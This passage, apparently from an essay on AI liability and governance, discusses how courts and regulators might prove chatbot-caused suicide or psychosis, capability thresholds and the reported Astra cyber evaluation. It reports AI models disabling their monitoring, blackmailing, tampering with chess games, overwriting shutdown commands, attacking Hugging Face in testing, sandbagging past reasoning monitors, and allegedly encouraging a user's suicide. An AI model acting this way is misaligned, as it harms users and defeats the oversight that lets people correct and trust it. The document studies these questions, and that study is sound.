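| Other non-users | 81,000 | 81 | 10 |
| All non-users | 86,000 | 181 | 21 |

Heavy users as a group have crises at 3.7 times the usual rate, far more than double. But comparing distressed people only with each other shows that the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can make this correction only if they recorded each person's distress before that person started using the chatbot. If they measured it afterwards, the correction may hide harm that the chatbot caused.

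To yield a useful RR, a study would have to define the exposure, for instance as more than an hour a day of personal conversation with a particular version of a chatbot. It would also need a record of each person's mental health beforehand, a comparison group, and diagnoses from doctors who did not know who had used the chatbot. If 30 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year, researchers would have to follow about 80,000 heavy users and 80,000 others for a year to have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk. If they then found 50 cases among the heavy users and 25 among the others, the 95% confidence interval for the RR would run from about 1.2 to 3.2, so a court still could not be confident that the risk had doubled. The experiment by Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks, and at that rate of illness the expected number of cases in a study of that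 size is about 0.02.

A cheaper study would start with the patients. Researchers could compare the chat histories of about 170 people who had just developed psychosis with those of 170 similar people who had not, using only chats from before the illness began. If a fifth of the healthy group were heavy chatbot users, a study of that size would probably detect a doubling of the risk of psychosis among heavy users.

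OpenAI may already have better data. Companies often test a new version by giving it to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one, and OpenAI ran such a test before its April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering. Because users were assigned at random, distress should have been equally common in both groups at the start. Comparing later signs of crisis in the two groups would largely avoid confounding, although the test may have been too small to detect rare injuries.

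### Whether a detailed log can replace epidemiology

Claimants can argue that they do not need an epidemiological study. Epidemiologists compare groups because they can't watch a chemical act inside a body, while a chat log may show a user changing his mind in response to a particular answer. If he recovered each time he stopped using the chatbot and relapsed each time he returned, that would be evidence that the chatbot caused his injury. Doctors use the same reasoning when they stop and restart a drug to see whether it is causing a symptom.

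Courts also decide whether one person's words led to another's suicide without asking for a relative risk. In Massachusetts, Michelle Carter was 17 when she urged her boyfriend by text and telephone to kill himself. The judge who convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 found the cause in the moment when her boyfriend had stopped his attempt and she told him to go on, not in her many earlier messages. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The alleged exchange in which ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from letting his family find out is similar evidence, though a court would still have to decide what he would have done without it.

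A company can reply that a log records what came before an injury, not what would have happened without the chatbot. The log leaves out arguments at home, missed medication and other websites. A user's delusions and the conversation may also shape each other. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide do not sue, so courts see only its alleged harms. Anyone who reads a log after a death already knows the outcome, which can make every dark remark look like a step towards the death.

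The history of breast implants supports the company's caution. The petition in JCCP 5431 relies on a 1992 decision that coordinated about 600 California implant suits. Women who sued over implants often had detailed medical histories in which an immune disease followed the surgery, and some juries awarded them millions of dollars. Gabriel and colleagues (1994) then compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not, and found a relative risk of 1.06 for connective tissue diseases. The confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so that study alone could not rule out a doubling of the risk. But in 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that implants caused such diseases.

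How much a chat log can prove therefore depends on the injury. Nobody needs a study to show that encouragement or practical help can contribute to a suicide, so when a chatbot gave either one shortly before a death, the log may provide most of the proof. A claim that months of conversation gave a healthy person a psychotic illness is closer to the implant cases. Many psychotic illnesses begin in early adulthood without any known trigger, and some would begin during heavy chatbot use by coincidence. For such a claim, a log can help an expert who uses differential etiology to rule causes in and out for one patient, but the expert still needs other evidence that a chatbot can cause the illness at all.

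### The user's own act

Even if ChatGPT's words contributed to a suicide, OpenAI can argue that the user's intervening decision was the legal cause. US courts traditionally accepted this argument from defendants who had only been negligent. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable if his conduct produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to kill himself. If the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, the defendant is not liable for the suicide. The court held that a defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable without proof of an irresistible impulse.

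A chat log can support either side on whether a user was in control. If it shows that he planned calmly over several weeks, OpenAI can say that he was. His family can answer that the calmness was a symptom, or that the chatbot had made his plans seem reasonable.

Many courts now also ask whether the later act was part of the danger that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone can't escape liability by arguing that the patient harmed himself, since its care should have prevented that. The Raines' case fits this reasoning well, because the safeguards they say failed were meant to prevent self-harm.

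OpenAI can respond that a chatbot company, unlike a hospital, does not accept responsibility for the people it serves. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to send him to a psychiatrist. That precedent would help OpenAI if the families complained only that ChatGPT had failed to rescue someone. But they also allege that it encouraged suicide and isolated users from their families, and a defendant can be liable for making things worse even without a special duty to rescue.

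English courts have moved further from the traditional rule. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident at work. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), it held the police liable for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, but halved the damages because he had chosen to act while of sound mind. California juries can also divide responsibility, so the family's claim could still succeed even if the user was found partly at fault.

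When a user harms somebody else, the company can also argue that it could not have known what the user planned. OpenAI makes this argument in a woman's lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman's chat log may settle the question, because a user who asked only general questions gave the company much less notice than one who described his plan.

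The same events can lead to claims over harm to a chatbot's user and harm to someone else. A Connecticut man who had discussed his delusions with ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself in 2025. Her estate's suit is part of JCCP 5431, in state court, while his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause the second case until the state court had finished. Daily Journal reports that the judge refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risk the company knew about. Evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts may not prove it knew that this man could become dangerous to his mother.

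## Acting on a capability before anyone is hurt

The families suing OpenAI have to explain deaths that have already happened. But when a company decides whether to release a model that can break into well-protected computers, there may be no victim yet, and waiting for one could be disastrous. AI companies and legislators have therefore written rules that apply once a model can do something dangerous, even if nobody has been hurt.

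### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do and the precautions its developer will take if the model can do it. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent testing group METR, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also control the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, neither of which requires any tendency to attack unasked. One is being able to find unknown flaws of every severity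 in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The other is being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for sabotage. A model reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The developer should then make "a strong argument" that this will not happen. At first the argument may rest mainly on what the model cannot do, but later it will probably also need evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage its users.

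Under both policies, a capability triggers the duty, and evidence of a low propensity can help the company meet it. The company has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas in a lawsuit the claimant usually has to show that the model was dangerous. But the company also decides whether it has shown this. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide.

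Crossing a threshold may also have no fixed consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others with weaker protections continued. The company now promises to delay only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

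The law leaves companies much of the same freedom. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful models, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that a developer must follow its plan but that the statute sets no minimum standard for it.

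SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for six weeks before announcing it. A rule that applied only on release would have come too late to prevent any harm the model did in that time.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it, though others must still show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, a signatory must define tiers based on a model's capabilities and may also use its propensities. It can go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must report its reasoning to the European AI Office.

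SB 53 treats actual incidents separately from thresholds. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count as an incident, though it may affect the company's assessment of the risk.

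A company's voluntary promise may not be part of the plan that SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and may define catastrophic risk differently from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents for its voluntary commitments and its legal duties. A state that accuses a company of ignoring its own threshold will first have to check which document contains that threshold.

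### From test result to release

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the threshold. Because of that doubt, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did with tools.

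Anthropic had faced a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4.6 in February. It concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

OpenAI kept testing Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI announced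 that Astra had reached Critical.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also had to be satisfied with its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if refusals were the only safeguard and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other protections, such as software that detects misuse, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected testers.

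OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. The process took four weeks to go from doubt to finding to release, and nobody had to show that Astra had harmed anyone. But "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider cannot tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate was good enough.

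A finding that a model has not reached a threshold needs particular care when the developer cannot undo the release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains why Meta let anyone download a model for writing code. Meta gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 10, while three openly available models solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that releasing its model would add little risk.

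Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in language models. But anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The results therefore support Meta's conclusion about unskilled attackers, but would be weaker evidence about skilled ones. Meta also tested propensity. Although its model added little new capability, it misbehaved about as often as most of the other models and much more often than gpt-oss-120b, which was already available.

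### The dispute over demonstrations

In a hacking test, the attack either works or it doesn't. It is harder to show that a model is scheming, the field's term for covertly pursuing goals its developers do not want.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would come up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

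Summerfield and his co-authors, from the UK AI Security Institute, see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield's team accepts as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and some of those may have been bad moves.

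They also object to contrived scenarios. In one experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after the researchers had put it under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. This shows that the model can blackmail someone, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so when used at work.

A control experiment could separate scheming from confusion. Suppose a model, told to pursue one goal at all costs, disables its monitoring in 30 of 100 trials after learning that its developers want something else. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as one with contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model sticks to the first instruction in about 30 of 100 trials there too, contradictory instructions may explain both results. If it does so in only 2, contradictory instructions probably don't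 explain why it disabled its monitoring.

Researchers who publish such demonstrations can reply that a single one refutes a claim that something is impossible. The critics themselves quote a study of simulated insider trading that offers its one example as "an existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice. This reply is sound if the example is what it appears to be. One real example of deception would refute a company's claim that its model can never deceive anyone, but it would not support a headline that models often do.

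The other reply is that some harms are too serious to wait for, so regulators have to learn what they can from artificial tests. For this purpose, the model's motive may matter less than the critics suggest, because an agent that switches off its monitoring is unmonitored even if it did so because its instructions were contradictory. The cause does affect the remedy, since clearer instructions might fix that problem but would not fix a model that hides what it is doing. The critics want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, and a regulator can act on a worrying result while asking for the experimental controls that were missing.

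### Incidents outside the scenarios

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tests whether behaviour seen in experiments also happens elsewhere. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models' safeguards were reduced for the company's cybersecurity tests and that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

Earlier experiments had found models breaking rules to reach a goal, such as by tampering with a chess game or overwriting a shutdown command. The attack was the same general kind of behaviour but had a real victim, so people can no longer reasonably say that models do this only in invented scenarios. But OpenAI had asked the models to develop attacks, so the incident is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when a customer asks it to book a flight. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its products at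 the time would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI then built an experiment from the incident by adding traps to the hardest tasks from the evaluation, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI points out that the 56% applies only to these conditions. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests were run, since none in 100 would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

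Astra's clean result is also harder to interpret because OpenAI found that the model had more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which monitors check for signs of trouble. When researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

In another experiment, closer to normal work, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some apparent misbehaviour therefore occurred outside the traps, although a flag is not a confirmed violation. These disclosures support the claim that dangerous behaviour seen in tests can also occur in real systems, but they do not show how often customers encounter it.

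### How likely a danger must be

A decision-maker can make two mistakes. One is to take precautions against a danger that does not exist, at a cost of C1. The other is to fail to take precautions against a danger that does exist, at a cost of C2. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of wrongly failing to act is p × C2. It is better to act when

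p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the same as the civil standard of proof. If C2 is nine times C1, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose a two-week delay costs $100 million and, if the model is dangerous, would prevent a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Then C1 is $100 million, the cost of the delay, and C2 is $9.9 billion, the damage minus the cost of the delay that would have prevented it.

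| What the delay saves if the model is dangerous | C2 | Delay if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $9.9 billion | 1% |
| $5 billion, because the delay prevents only half the damage | $4.9 billion | 2% |
| $1 billion, because the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage | $0.9 billion | 10% |

A company that considers only its own money would use the last row and so accept ten times as much risk as the public should want it to.

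OpenAI uses a low threshold when it monitors its own agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff have 30 minutes to investigate a likely breach of a critical security boundary and should pause the activity if they cannot establish that it is a false alarm. A mistaken pause wastes some time and computing power, but mistakenly continuing could allow another attack.

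The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution. If the harm from the disaster (C2) is a million times the harm from the precaution (C1), the rule justifies the precaution once the probability that the model is dangerous (p) exceeds about one in a million. C1 may also be larger than it looks. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and an engineer who cannot get help may leave a dangerous flaw unrepaired. An alarming demonstration should raise p only if a safe model would have been less likely to produce the same result, which is another reason to run controls.

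The threshold for compensation should be different because the harm has already happened and the court is deciding who should bear the loss. Wrongly making a company pay $1 million is about as bad as wrongly leaving a victim with a $1 million loss, so a 50% threshold makes sense. The two errors are less equal when a regulator is considering a precaution, because it can usually lift the precaution when better evidence arrives, but nobody can undo a large cyberattack.

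The two decisions also depend on different facts. OpenAI's finding about Astra could justify restricting who uses it, but a hospital could not rely on that finding to prove that criminals had used Astra against its computers.

### Reasons not to test or keep logs

Most of the evidence for these decisions comes from the companies, and the law can give them reasons not to produce it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains that testing a product creates evidence for future claimants. The results may help prove that the product caused an injury. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can cite its tests as proof of care, but it may decide that not testing is legally safer. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals because regulators put more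 pressure on carmakers and chemical companies to test.

Requiring claimants to prove a specific instance can similarly discourage companies from keeping logs. If a company runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If the company instead lets anyone download the model, victims will often be unable to prove which model the criminal used, so the riskier kind of release can give the company more protection from lawsuits.

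One remedy is to make testing and record-keeping compulsory. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI admits that making one as rigorous for AI will be difficult. Delaney and colleagues propose reports organised around means, motive and opportunity. For a model acting on its own, these are roughly its capabilities, its propensities, and what it can access and how it is overseen.

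Duties to monitor AI models and keep records of their use have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Keeping every conversation would also threaten users' privacy, as the dispute over ChatGPT's logs showed. A narrower duty to keep a dated record of each model version, system prompt and filter would reveal nothing about users and would still help an expert recreate the conditions of a contested answer.

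Another remedy is to protect good-faith testing. A legislature could stop claimants from using a test result to prove fault if the company reported the problem and promptly acted on it. US law already excludes most evidence of repairs made after an injury, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. But protecting test results could hide the best evidence that a company knew of a danger, so the protection should not cover a company that found a problem and did nothing.

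Ramakrishnan suggests additional damages against developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not employ independent evaluators. He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, for example, a jury could infer the company's negligence from that fact alone. Claimants would depend less on the company's internal tests, though he acknowledges that they would also have less reason to investigate and publicise what the company did wrong.

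The law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove negligence at all. He argues that claimants may be unable to show that more testing would have prevented their injuries. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the negligence is clear, and that strict liability works badly when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage and has a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns work out what each would cost the developer:

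| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Developer's expected cost if always liable | Developer's cost if courts accept the programme as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

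Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer, which cannot lose more than its $5 billion. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer should choose it, because it would pay $50 million rather than an expected $60 million with the basic one. Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his claim that a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy, while the expected damage to everyone else would be $1.8 billion higher.

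The example does support his wider conclusion that liability cannot replace rules that apply before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued that such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He wants independent experts or officials to have legal power to check what developers do.

Finding independent experts may be difficult. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside testers used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and need their cooperation to examine the models. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it selects them itself, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company.
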